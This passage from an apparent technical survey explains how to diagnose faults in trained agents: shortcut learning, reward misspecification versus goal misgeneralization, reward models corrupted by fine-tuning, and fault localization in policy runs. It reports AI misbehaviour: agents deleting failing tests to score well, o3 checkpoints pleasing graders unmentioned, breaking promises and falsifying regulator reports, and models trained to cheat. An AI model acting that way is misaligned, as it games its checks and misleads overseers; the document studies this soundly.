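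The problem persists in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that models built on different vision-language networks differ substantially in how readily they learn visual shortcuts, such as associating a task with a camera angle instead of the instruction. Training that discourages these shortcuts often eliminated them, in simulation and on real robots. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) measures how much success drops when the camera, lighting, background or sensor noise changes.

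Changing irrelevant details such as lighting is not a sufficient test, because a robot that always makes the same movement would pass it. *PerturBot* (2026) uses a score that also requires the action to change when the relevant evidence changes. Task success can't replace this score, because a policy may succeed more often by following a shortcut more consistently.

### Why importance maps are weak evidence

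An importance map highlights the parts of an image that most influence the policy's output. It shows which pixels mattered but not which rule the policy applied to them. If the green door is always to the east in the training simulator, a robot that steers for the green door and one that learned to go east can have identical maps. Swapping the door colors in the image distinguishes them, because only the first robot changes direction.

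Evidence from inside the network has a similar weakness. *When Listening Becomes Easier* found that visual shortcuts consistently entered the models' early layers, but the models differed in how far their later layers corrected these shortcuts. Finding a cue in a network therefore doesn't prove that the agent's action depends on it. Maps are more useful for choosing which feature to intervene on.

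### Who is at fault when a reliable cue fails

*CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. This works in every demonstration and fails when somebody moves the bowl. The camera shows the bowl exactly where it is, so by the standard used for the warehouse robot, the observation is sound. Other standards lead to other verdicts:

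| What the specification requires | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The policy finds the cup wherever it stands | Policy |
| The demonstrations vary everything that may vary in use | Training data |
| The observation contains only what the task needs | Observation |
| The kitchen keeps the bowl beside the cup | Environment |

Antonante and colleagues count a network as faulty if it runs correctly but makes a wrong prediction on unfamiliar input, which would put the fault in the policy. That definition seems too strict when the demonstrations give no reason to prefer the cup. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a case in which copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem. No amount of further data removes the shortcut, and it is hard to call the learner defective when it has solved its problem exactly.

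Requiring the observation to contain only what the task needs is also a doubtful standard, because a misleading input often carries useful information. A car's recent path helps with driving even though it reveals the previous action. The standard for training data is the most practical of the four, since engineers can check it before training and fix a failure by moving the bowl. But it covers only the features that somebody thought to vary, and the warehouse robot's list of four components doesn't include training data.

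The policy may also rely on the cue because the reward does. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which rewards learned from people's preferences showed causal confusion even with many comparisons. A policy that maximizes such a reward will follow the cue without being faulty itself. Engineers who find that a policy relies on a cue should therefore change the same cue in the reward model's input and check whether the score changes.

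## Separating a wrong reward from a wrongly learned goal

A policy may follow a misleading cue because its reward function rewards following the cue, or because it learned the wrong goal from a correct reward function. Engineers need to know which, since changing a reward function that was already correct won't fix the fault. The agent's behavior alone cannot show which cause is responsible.

### Why behavior does not reveal the reward

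Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this while studying how to infer what people want from what they do. Their argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. A pair explains a policy π if

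p(R) = π

Every reward function can explain every policy, because for any π there is a planner that ignores its input and returns π. Suppose the warehouse robot has a single choice, between the green door and the blue one, and always picks blue. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for blue | Reward for green |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
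| Picks blue whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |

The robot makes the same choices whether the reward or the planner is at fault. If the door it picks has the higher reward, the developers need to correct the reward. If that door has the lower reward, the reward already favors the green door and the planner is at fault.

A preference for the simplest explanation favors the three pairs in the table over a realistic account of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A pair that explains π contains enough information to generate π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. The three pairs, which the paper calls degenerate, come close to this minimum because each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. A realistic account needs more information, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for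 chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine.

Simplicity also fails to separate a planner-reward pair from its opposite, because reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimize instead of maximize gives the same policy and barely lengthens the program. This part of the argument is a proof, given a reasonable choice of programming language. The claim that realistic accounts are more complex than degenerate ones is a conjecture, and it is less convincing for a robot than for a person. The true account of a well-trained robot may be as short as the degenerate ones, but simplicity still couldn't single it out if they were equally short.

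An assumption about the planner makes the question answerable again. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption because observation cannot establish it. One such assumption is that the learner L in the warehouse example meets its standard, which is that its policy nearly maximizes its reward. If the robot meets this standard, the reward must favor the blue door. But an engineer who suspects the learner is at fault cannot assume that it meets the standard.

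### What stays open when the planner is known

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of the reward remains undetermined when the planner is known and data are unlimited. An optimal policy reveals only which actions are best. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ doesn't change the best actions, where Φ gives each state an arbitrary number (zero for states that end the task).

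People's comparisons of short pieces of behavior can reveal much more. If people make mistakes more often when two pieces are close in value, and we know how the error rate depends on the difference, the comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen in that environment. Comparisons without mistakes reveal less because they show only which piece is better, while the frequency of mistakes also shows by how much.

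The remaining uncertainty is often harmless. If every candidate reward has the same best policy, it doesn't matter which one is true. It can matter once the environment changes. Suppose a step toward the door succeeds 90% of the time and the robot slips 10% of the time. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for a slip averages 9, as does a reward of 5 for success and 45 for a slip, so the robot's policy would be the same under both. In a building where it slips half the time, the averages are 5 and 25, so under the second reward the robot would seek out slippery floors. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from a policy is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently to the agent's actions.

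Data from several environments can narrow the candidates, and so can combining kinds of data that leave different gaps. Both methods work when the agent's planner is known. Armstrong and Mindermann show that watching an agent of unknown rationality, even in every environment, would not be enough to determine which candidate is correct.

Another possibility is to look inside the agent. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money, in which case her decision procedure estimates her chances of winning from her cards and calls if they are above half. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, in which case it estimates her chances from his confidence and calls if they are below half. An observer could tell these exactly opposite rewards apart by inspecting the procedure, but only if they knew what each quantity in it stood for,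 and the numbers inside a neural network have no labels.

### Scoring runs twice

Unlike someone studying Alice, developers of a trained agent have the reward. They wrote the code or trained the model that produced the scores, so they can use it to rescore anything the agent did. In the robot's signature table, rescoring was the only test that distinguished a faulty reward from a fault in the learner.

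Researchers have often judged a reward by training a policy on it and watching the policy's behavior. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this method can't distinguish a reward that misses what users want from training that failed to optimize the reward. Rescoring avoids this problem because it involves no new training.

The test needs good and bad runs of the same tasks, and someone or something other than the reward to say which are which. Take three coding agents whose reward is the share of unit tests that pass. For each agent, a reviewer reads the code and picks out 40 good runs and 40 bad ones. The figures are invented:

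| Agent | Mean reward of good runs | Mean reward of bad runs | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.95 | Reward, which favors bad work |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | Reward, which misses the difference |
| C | 0.95 | 0.20 | Learning or search |

OpenAI's goblin metaphors, which a reward for playfulness favored, resemble agent A's bad runs.

The good runs matter because a score means little without a comparison. In Jueng's grid, the return from the +5 pit looks respectable unless it is compared with the return from reaching the goal. If an agent never succeeds, a person or a planner has to supply the good runs.

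Averages can hide a mixture of faults. Suppose 10 of an agent's 40 bad runs earned 1.0 because it deleted the failing tests, and the other 30 earned 0.1. The mean is 0.325, which suggests a learning problem like agent C's, although the reward is at fault in a quarter of them. Comparing good and bad runs within each task would expose this.

When bad runs score low, engineers still have to find out what went wrong in training, and scores from the training environment help. An agent that explored too little scores below the achievable maximum even in the training environment, as Jueng's agents did, while an agent that learned the wrong goal scores near the maximum there and scores low only when conditions differ from training.

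The reviewer's judgment has to be independent of the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on evaluators' feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. If the same evaluators judged the runs, their verdicts would agree with the reward and the fault would stay hidden.

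The environment can also cause a high score for a bad run. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, a forum post, discusses a game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders exploited a glitch to throw away a ramp that the seekers needed. The post argues that the simulator's physics was at fault as well as the reward, which people usually blame. Rescoring shows that the trick raised the hiders' reward. Checking the run against a physical law, as in the Reacher tests, could show whether the trick should have been possible.

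### The coin at the end of the level

The robot that learned "go east" is an invented example of goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

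The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. A run that misses the coin receives no reward, so rescoring gives a clear result. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent with a badly specified reward would have scored well while misbehaving.

Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found it anywhere in the level.

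Langosco and colleagues also examined their agents' actor, which is the policy, separately from the critic, which estimates the future return from each state and guides the actor's training. To find out what the critic had learned, they compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

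They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, it should have stopped at the wall, where the critic's estimate was highest. Instead, it kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, although the developers wanted the agent to get the coin.

An engineer who inferred the policy's goal from the critic would therefore have been wrong. The warehouse example treats the learner L as one component, but L can contain several faults, and Langosco and colleagues warn that an actor might pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values. The permeable wall was also needed to find the actor's rule, because "go right" and "go to the wall" produce the same behavior in every ordinary level.

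### Whether it counts as a fault

In CoinRun, the code gave reward for reaching the coin, the observations showed the coin, the game worked, and the policy got close to the maximum reward in training. As with the "go east" robot, no component is faulty if judged only on training.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a policy that pursues a substitute goal can be accepted. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the substitute goal perfectly in that level and still do badly at the true goal. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and developers accept any policy within 0.02 of the best average return. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that always pursues the substitute goal loses at most 0.01, so it passes. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, not that training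 will find it. In CoinRun, making 2% of training levels distinguishing was often enough to prevent the problem. But in a maze where the cheese was usually in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using the corner as its goal until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, minimax regret. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy earns in a level and the most any policy could earn there. Training searches for levels with high regret and concentrates on them, so an agent that ignores the cheese keeps meeting levels where ignoring it loses reward. In their experiments, these methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on randomly chosen levels, though they did not always prevent it. The approach assumes that developers can train in the distinguishing levels and that the reward is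 reliable there. The second assumption is optimistic, because developers are least likely to have checked the reward in rare situations.

This criterion also gives a usable standard for L, which is low regret in every level that the specification lists. The CoinRun policy is then faulty if the list includes levels with the coin elsewhere. Someone still has to write the list and decide how much regret is too much. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out the same gap in the formal definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires "low" reward without specifying what counts as low.

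Sometimes nobody has decided what the correct behavior would be. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a symptom of a fault only if the developers cared about shape rather than color, and the training reward did not specify which.

The forum post *Outer vs inner misalignment* separates such failures into those due mainly to incorrect training rewards and those due mainly to inductive biases, which lead a learner to adopt one rule when several fit its experience. Another post, *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, instead proposes listing everything that might have helped. For CoinRun, its candidates include more varied levels, an algorithm that explores longer, and extra reward for reaching the coin quickly. The extra reward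 would not have helped while the coin was always at the end of the level, because an agent that only ran right would collect it too. A reader of the post objected that such a list doesn't divide the problem into parts that could be solved separately.

It seems best to blame the training in CoinRun, as with the robot that found the cup by its bowl, because the learner could only have guessed which goal was intended. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals can produce an agent with the wrong one.

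The relevant training may also have happened long before the last stage. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes 108 agents trained to find an object of a particular shape and color in a maze. Most were then trained in a second stage with another object. When the agents were later tested on 276 pairs of objects, a single ranking of the objects predicted which one an agent would favor in about 90% of pairs held back for testing. Features of the first object still attracted agents after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. An agent's unwanted goal can therefore be left over from a stage whose reward was correct at the time, and rescoring with the latest reward will not reveal where the goal came from.

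### Policies that pursue the grader's approval

Another substitute goal a language model may learn is to produce whatever its grader scores highly. This is especially hard to detect because the model behaves correctly whenever the grader scores correctly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one transcript, selected as a striking case, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even ones.

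A model's written reasoning is not enough to measure its tendency to please its grader. In tests designed to provoke this behavior, two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 acted to please the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but mentioned the grader in only 30–32%, so they sometimes acted this way without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what a model has learned about its grader and check whether its behavior changes too.

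The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented the grader's preference as fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been a poor test, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize the test. The documents described only what graders reward, not how models respond, so that the model could not copy the behavior from them.

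A single invented preference gave ambiguous results. If a model has learned that graders like a certain coding style and starts to use it, it may have inferred that users like it as well. So the researchers set the grader against someone else. In one copy of the model, the documents said that the grader wanted style f and users wanted the opposite, and in the other copy they said the reverse. The measure is

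grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when users want f

A positive gap means the model favors the style the grader prefers. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. In the documents, the grader's preference conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted, or with an invented European law.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints saved at successive points in a reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the growth was not just a general increase in responsiveness to documents.

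The result also held for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Documents told one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and told the other copy the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Difference |
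|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model could falsify reports to regulators showed the same pattern.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority. On short programming tasks the measure identified the right authority for all three, but on three other tests the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In one, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

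This is good evidence that the tendency grew during that run, though it comes from only one run of one model family. A small gap elsewhere would be harder to interpret. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and models did not always apply what they had learned from the documents in complicated tasks. Fine-tuning also creates a new model, whose behavior may differ from the original's in other ways.

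Rescoring therefore cannot detect reward-seeking. Suppose a grader mistakenly rewards finishing a task by breaking a promise. The bad runs score high, so engineers correctly blame the reward and fix it. After more training, the model keeps its promises and the fault seems to be gone. But a reward-seeking model has only learned that the grader now rewards honesty, and it may break its promises again in settings that appear ungraded. Finding this second fault requires an intervention like the one Højmark and colleagues used.

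### When the reward model is at fault

Rescoring assumes a fixed reward that engineers can inspect. For language models, the reward often comes from a reward model, which can generalize just as badly as a policy. To test how badly, Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned two leading open reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions. In each pair, the harmful answer was labeled as better than the sound one.

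The researchers then tested the models on 799 new pairs covering eight kinds of advice. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model never preferred the harmful answer. After the medical training, it did so in 86.0% of pairs from the seven other fields, including law, careers and home safety. After the financial training, the figure was 97.3%. The effect was weaker on eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, where the rates were 16.9% after the medical training and 36.9% after the financial training.

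A developer who downloads a reward model and checks only its overall score on a standard benchmark could easily miss the problem. On RewardBench 2, the damaged Llama models lost about five points overall and still beat the untouched Qwen model. Their scores on the benchmark's safety questions fell by 6.6 and 11.0 points, which is noticeable but too little to suggest that the models prefer harmful advice almost everywhere.

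As a control, Puri and Prakash trained another copy on medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label marked the politer one as better. This copy scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of the test pairs, so the content of the labels caused most of the reversal. But the control training also shrank the average lead of sound answers over harmful ones from about 37 points of reward to 3, which leaves much less room for error.

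The network's internal activity explains the difference. A reward model scores an answer by comparing the direction of the activity at its last token with a fixed set of weights. In the original Llama model, the directions for sound and harmful answers were 27.6° apart. Harmful training reduced this angle to about 3.5° and politeness training reduced it to about 4°, so the narrowing seems to be a side effect of fine-tuning on a narrow subject. Only harmful training also moved the direction for harmful answers closer to the one that earns a high score.

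Language models trained on the same pairs changed less. The Llama language model preferred harmful answers in at most 71.2% of pairs, up from 24.8%. The comparison is rough because Puri and Prakash had to measure the model's preference from the probability it gave each answer.

If rescoring shows that a reward model favors bad answers, the engineer has to diagnose the reward model in the same way as the policy. Its labels may be wrong, or it may have generalized badly from correct labels. In the medical case, the labels explain why the model prefers harmful medical advice, but not why it also prefers harmful advice about law and home safety, which no label covered. Scoring only the training pairs would reveal the medical problem but not its spread to other subjects, so the test pairs have to cover subjects that the labels did not.

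Engineers who still have an earlier reward model they trust can compare the current model with it directly. Gleave and colleagues define a distance between reward functions that ignores differences which never affect the best policy, so the comparison requires no policy training. Engineers without a trusted model have to probe the current one. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) did this with importance maps and altered inputs, and found that learned rewards sometimes relied on surprising rules. Altering inputs is the stronger of these two tests, as it is for policies.

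## Finding the failed action or faulty decision in a policy's run

Engineers who know which component is at fault may still need to find the step at which a run went wrong. A run can contain hundreds of actions, most of them harmless. The cause may be a failed action, where the policy chose well but the machine did something else, or a faulty decision, where the policy chose badly. Model-based diagnosis of trained policies has so far dealt mainly with failed actions. Finding a faulty decision takes either statistics over many runs or a search for a better alternative.

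### Locating a failed action

*Diagnosing Non-Intermittent Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning Policy Executions* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2024) is the most direct application of model-based diagnosis to trained policies. The method runs the policy in a simulator from the real agent's starting state and compares the simulated states with those the agent passed through. If the two differ, at least one action did not have its normal effect.

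Their example is MountainCar, a standard test environment in which a car in a valley has to climb the hill on its right by building up speed. It can accelerate left (L), do nothing (N) or accelerate right (R). In a healthy run, the policy takes ten actions:

R, R, R, N, N, L, L, L, R, R

Suppose a fault makes the car do nothing whenever the policy selects L. Actions 6, 7 and 8 then fail, and the car never reaches its goal. The engineers have only four recorded states: the starting state (S₀) and the states after actions 5, 7 and 10 (S₅, S₇ and S₁₀).

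The first algorithm, WFMa, uses a weak fault model, which describes only what healthy actions do. It simulates the healthy run and checks each recorded state against it in turn. S₅ matches the simulation but S₇ does not, so WFMa returns steps 5, 6 and 7 as the possible times of the first failure. This window is one step too wide, because the paper's own theorem places the first failure after the last matching state, which leaves only steps 6 and 7.

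The second algorithm, SFMa, uses a strong fault model. Engineers give it a list of fault modes, each of which specifies what the car does in place of the action the policy ordered:

| Fault mode | L becomes | N becomes | R becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | N | N | R |
| f₂ | L | N | N |
| f₃ | R | N | R |

SFMa eliminates the modes that disagree with the record:

1. It starts one simulated run for each fault mode. At every step, the policy chooses an action for the simulated state, the fault mode alters that action, and the simulator computes the next state.
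2. At step 5, the car in the f₂ run is in the wrong place, because f₂ has canceled every push to the right. SFMa removes f₂.
3. The f₁ and f₃ runs both match S₅, because the policy has not yet ordered L. By step 7, the car in the f₃ run has accelerated right where the real car coasted. SFMa removes f₃.
4. Only f₁ remains, so SFMa stops and returns it.

This answer is more useful to a technician than a window of steps, because it identifies the action that fails and what happens instead.

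### What the guarantees depend on

Natan and colleagues prove that the first failure always lies in WFMa's window, assuming that a failed action changes the next recorded state. This is the exoneration assumption applied to actions. If two errors cancel out before the next recorded state, WFMa will miss both and may put the window too late.

They also prove that SFMa returns every fault mode that fits the record and no others. But the algorithm stops as soon as one mode is left, so in the example it never compares f₁ with S₁₀. Stopping early is harmless if the list contains the real fault, since the real fault's simulated run always matches the record. If the list omits the real fault, the last mode left may be wrong, and SFMa will return it without testing it further.

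Both algorithms need an accurate simulator and assume that the environment and the policy are deterministic. They also assume that only one fault mode is present, although it may affect several actions, and that the fault is persistent, so every L fails in the same way. Because the fault is persistent, WFMa's running time grows in proportion to the number of steps, and SFMa's in proportion to the number of steps times the number of fault modes. If the fault were intermittent, each affected action might or might not have failed, and 20 such actions would allow more than a million different runs.

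The researchers tested the algorithms on MountainCar and three other environments, with up to ten fault modes each. SFMa's running time rose linearly with the number of modes, as expected. Recording more states made the algorithms up to 6.5 times faster, because they found a mismatch sooner. The researchers measured only running time, so the experiments don't show how wide the windows usually are or how often several fault modes remain possible.

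### A method that treats the policy as correct

This approach treats whatever the policy orders as right, and an action fails only when the agent does something else. It therefore can't find a fault that the policy learned. Suppose the warehouse robot learned "go east" and takes its parcels to the blue door. The simulator runs the same policy with the same layout, so the simulated robot goes to the blue door too. The two runs match in every state, so there is nothing to diagnose.

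A sloping floor would produce a mismatch, because the real robot drifts and the simulated one does not. A camera that swaps colors would also produce one, because the simulator gives the policy the true state. The simulated robot would head for the green door and the real one for the blue. WFMa would then report a failed steering action even though the steering worked. Logging both the chosen and the executed action, as Bista advises, would prevent this mistake, since the two would agree.

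Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, define a more general problem, which they call RL Diagnosis, or RLDX. It starts from a policy π, a simulator χ, a sequence of observations Obs and a threshold T. A function rates from 0 to 1 how likely the observations are if every action worked normally, and there is something to diagnose when

consistent(Obs, π, χ) ≤ T

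The threshold allows for randomness. Suppose a robot on ice slides sideways in 20% of its moves. One slide is normal, but five in a row would happen by chance only about 0.03% of the time.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as a component. They can treat each type of action, such as "steer left", as one component, or treat each action in each state as a separate component, which gives a more precise diagnosis but takes more computing. According to the paper, diagnosis is harder when the environment or the policy is random, when faults are intermittent, and when the record has gaps or contains only part of each state. With a random policy in a random environment, an algorithm may have to consider several possible actions at every step and several outcomes for each.

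To let researchers test algorithms on these cases, Natan and colleagues published recorded runs from seven environments: Acrobot, CartPole, MountainCar, Taxi, FrozenLake, Breakout and Pong. CartPole has 3,000 runs because its two actions allow only three fault modes instead of ten, and each of the other environments has 10,000. At each step of a faulty run, software has a set probability of replacing the policy's chosen action with another. The records contain every state, and researchers can hide some to make the task harder. Because the software changes actions only after the policy has chosen them, a high score on this benchmark would not show whether an algorithm can find learned faults.

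### Comparing failing runs with passing ones

Software testers have long used a statistical method to find faulty lines of code. They run many tests, record which lines each test executes, and look for lines that appear often in failing tests and seldom in passing ones. For a trained agent, states can take the place of lines. A common formula for ranking them is the Ochiai score, which comes from a 1957 study of the distribution of fish around Japan:

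score(s) = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here f is the number of failing runs that visit state s, p is the number of passing runs that visit it, and F is the total number of failing runs. Suppose an agent makes 20 runs and fails in 8 of them:

| Runs that visit the state | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 failing, 1 passing | 7 / √(8 × 8) | 0.875 |
| All 20 | 8 / √(8 × 20) | 0.63 |
| 2 failing, 0 passing | 2 / √(8 × 2) | 0.50 |

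The first state is worth inspecting. The second might be the starting point, which every run visits, and its score of 0.63 means very little. Yet it ranks above the third state, even though every run that visited the third state failed. A rare state that always leads to failure can therefore rank low.

Morán, Bertolino and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Localization for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a variant of this score on faults that agents had learned. In CartPole, where a cart moves left or right to balance a pole, they divided the pole's angle into 20 ranges and changed the reward in one range to −25, so agents learned to avoid a harmless angle. They did the same with the rocket's horizontal position in LunarLander. They trained 30 agents in each environment, ran each agent 100 times, and counted the half of the runs with the lowest returns as failures. The score ranked the range with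 the wrong reward at or near the top.

The planted fault was easy to find. In the paper's worked example, returns fall as low as −68. CartPole normally gives a reward of 1 for each step, so these returns must include the planted penalty. Visiting the faulty range therefore lowered a run's return and made the run more likely to count as a failure. Engineers who judged the runs by the intended reward would have a much weaker signal, especially if the agent had learned to avoid that range.

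The neighboring ranges also ranked high, although their rewards were correct, because a pole usually passes through them just before or after the faulty one. Correlation can also mislead because a state that follows a fatal mistake appears only in failing runs, so it can score higher than the state in which the policy made the mistake. Passing runs can contain mistakes too, as *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* points out for language-model agents, which often repair their own errors.

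 The 2026 paper therefore checks the actions in successful runs for such errors before it computes an Ochiai-style score.

### Ranking decisions by changing them

Engineers can get better evidence by changing the policy's decisions than by only watching them. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to apply statistical fault localization to reinforcement learning. When an agent reaches a new state during a run, the program sometimes replaces the policy's action with a default one, such as repeating the previous action, and it keeps to that choice if the agent returns to the same state. After many such runs, a state ranks high if runs tended to pass when the agent used the policy's own action there and to fail when it used the default.

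To check the ranking, the researchers built simplified policies that keep the original decisions only in the top-ranked states and use the default action everywhere else. In CartPole, keeping the original decisions in 31% of states was enough to recover 90% of the original performance, while a random ranking needed 65%. The method did less well on Atari, where no simplified policy recovered 90% in 6 of 23 games. In StarGunner, 40% of states were enough, but the agent spent 99% of its steps in them, so the policy was hardly simpler in practice.

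This ranking shows which decisions matter, but an important decision may be correct. The researchers also compared a good CartPole policy with a poor one. The two agreed on 80% of their actions in the top 10% of states and differed mostly in lower-ranked states. An engineer who searched for the poor policy's mistakes from the top of the ranking would mostly find decisions that the good policy makes too.

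McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, measure the effect of each decision as the return after the policy's own action in a state minus the average return after a random action there, leaving the rest of the policy unchanged. In 20 grid worlds with lava, this ranking did about as well as the earlier statistical one. One likely reason is that the earlier method already changes actions at random, so its correlations reflect the effects of those changes. Morán and colleagues' method only observes runs, so its correlations may not reflect the effects of actions.

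### Decisions that make failure unavoidable

A policy isn't to blame for a failure that no policy could have avoided. *Debugging a Policy* built a testing method on this idea, in which a state counts as a bug only if some other policy would do better from there. But if a car hits a wall, every earlier state from which a better driver would have avoided the crash also counts as a bug. That can include the corner the car turned 27 steps before, so the engineer still doesn't know which decision caused the crash.

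Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, answer that question for safety failures. They call a state safe if some policy can avoid failure from there whatever the random outcomes. A fault is a decision the tested policy makes in a safe state that could lead directly to an unsafe one.

In one of their test domains, a truck drives along a line and must not pass the end. In a simplified version, the truck starts at rest at position 0, and the line ends at position 10. Each decision changes the truck's speed by at most 1, and the truck then moves a number of positions equal to its new speed. A truck at speed v that brakes as hard as possible travels another v(v − 1)/2 positions before it stops.

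| Decision | Position after | Speed after | Distance needed to stop | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2. Accelerate | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3. Accelerate | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Accelerate | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 5. Brake | 13 | 3 | | Past the end |

The truck leaves the line at decision 5, but the fault is decision 4, after which no action could have kept the truck on the line. The first three decisions are not faults, though they may look reckless, because each left the truck able to stop. After decision 3, it could still have stopped at position 9.

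The definition ignores probabilities. If the brakes could fail at any step, in the worst case they would fail every time. No moving truck would then be safe, and the fault would be decision 1, even if brake failures were extremely rare.

### Searching for a safe alternative

To prove that a decision is a fault, a program has to show that a safe policy exists before it and that none exists after at least one of its outcomes. Formally, each state has a value V*, which is 1 in a failure state and otherwise satisfies

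V*(s) = min over actions a of ( max over outcomes s′ of V*(s′) )

The maximum stands for the worst outcome of an action, and the minimum for the best choice of action. A state is safe if its value is 0.

Jain and colleagues first look for unsafe runs by steering random outcomes toward failure, which finds many more than ordinary random sampling does. Their algorithm TarjanSafe then works backward along each unsafe run. For each state, it tries an action and follows every possible outcome. If any outcome leads to certain failure, it tries the next action, and if every action has such an outcome, it marks the state as unsafe. If the outcomes lead back to states already under examination, the agent can circle among them forever without failing, which counts as safe. The algorithm stores its results so it doesn't repeat the work for earlier states in the run.

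In tests on 13 sets of planning and control tasks, the program found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and almost always exactly one. For most individual states, it took a fraction of a second to decide whether the state was safe. Proving that a state is unsafe can take much longer, because the program has to rule out every alternative.

The researchers also tested whether the agent could stay safe by departing from its policy only once or twice in a run. If it could, engineers could repair the policy with very few changes. But the restriction made safe states harder to confirm, since the agent could no longer escape by circling in a way its policy would not choose, and the search recognized far fewer bugs.

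In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) show that TarjanSafe can become extremely slow. They construct a layered task in which d layers contain only 2d + 2 states but 2ᵈ paths, and the algorithm has to follow every path. With 30 layers, there are 62 states and more than a billion paths.

Their replacement, iPI, starts with a candidate policy, marks unsafe states as it finds them, and changes the policy only where necessary. Its worst-case running time is polynomial in the number of states. It was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the earlier tasks and exponentially faster at confirming safe states in a version of Flappy Bird.

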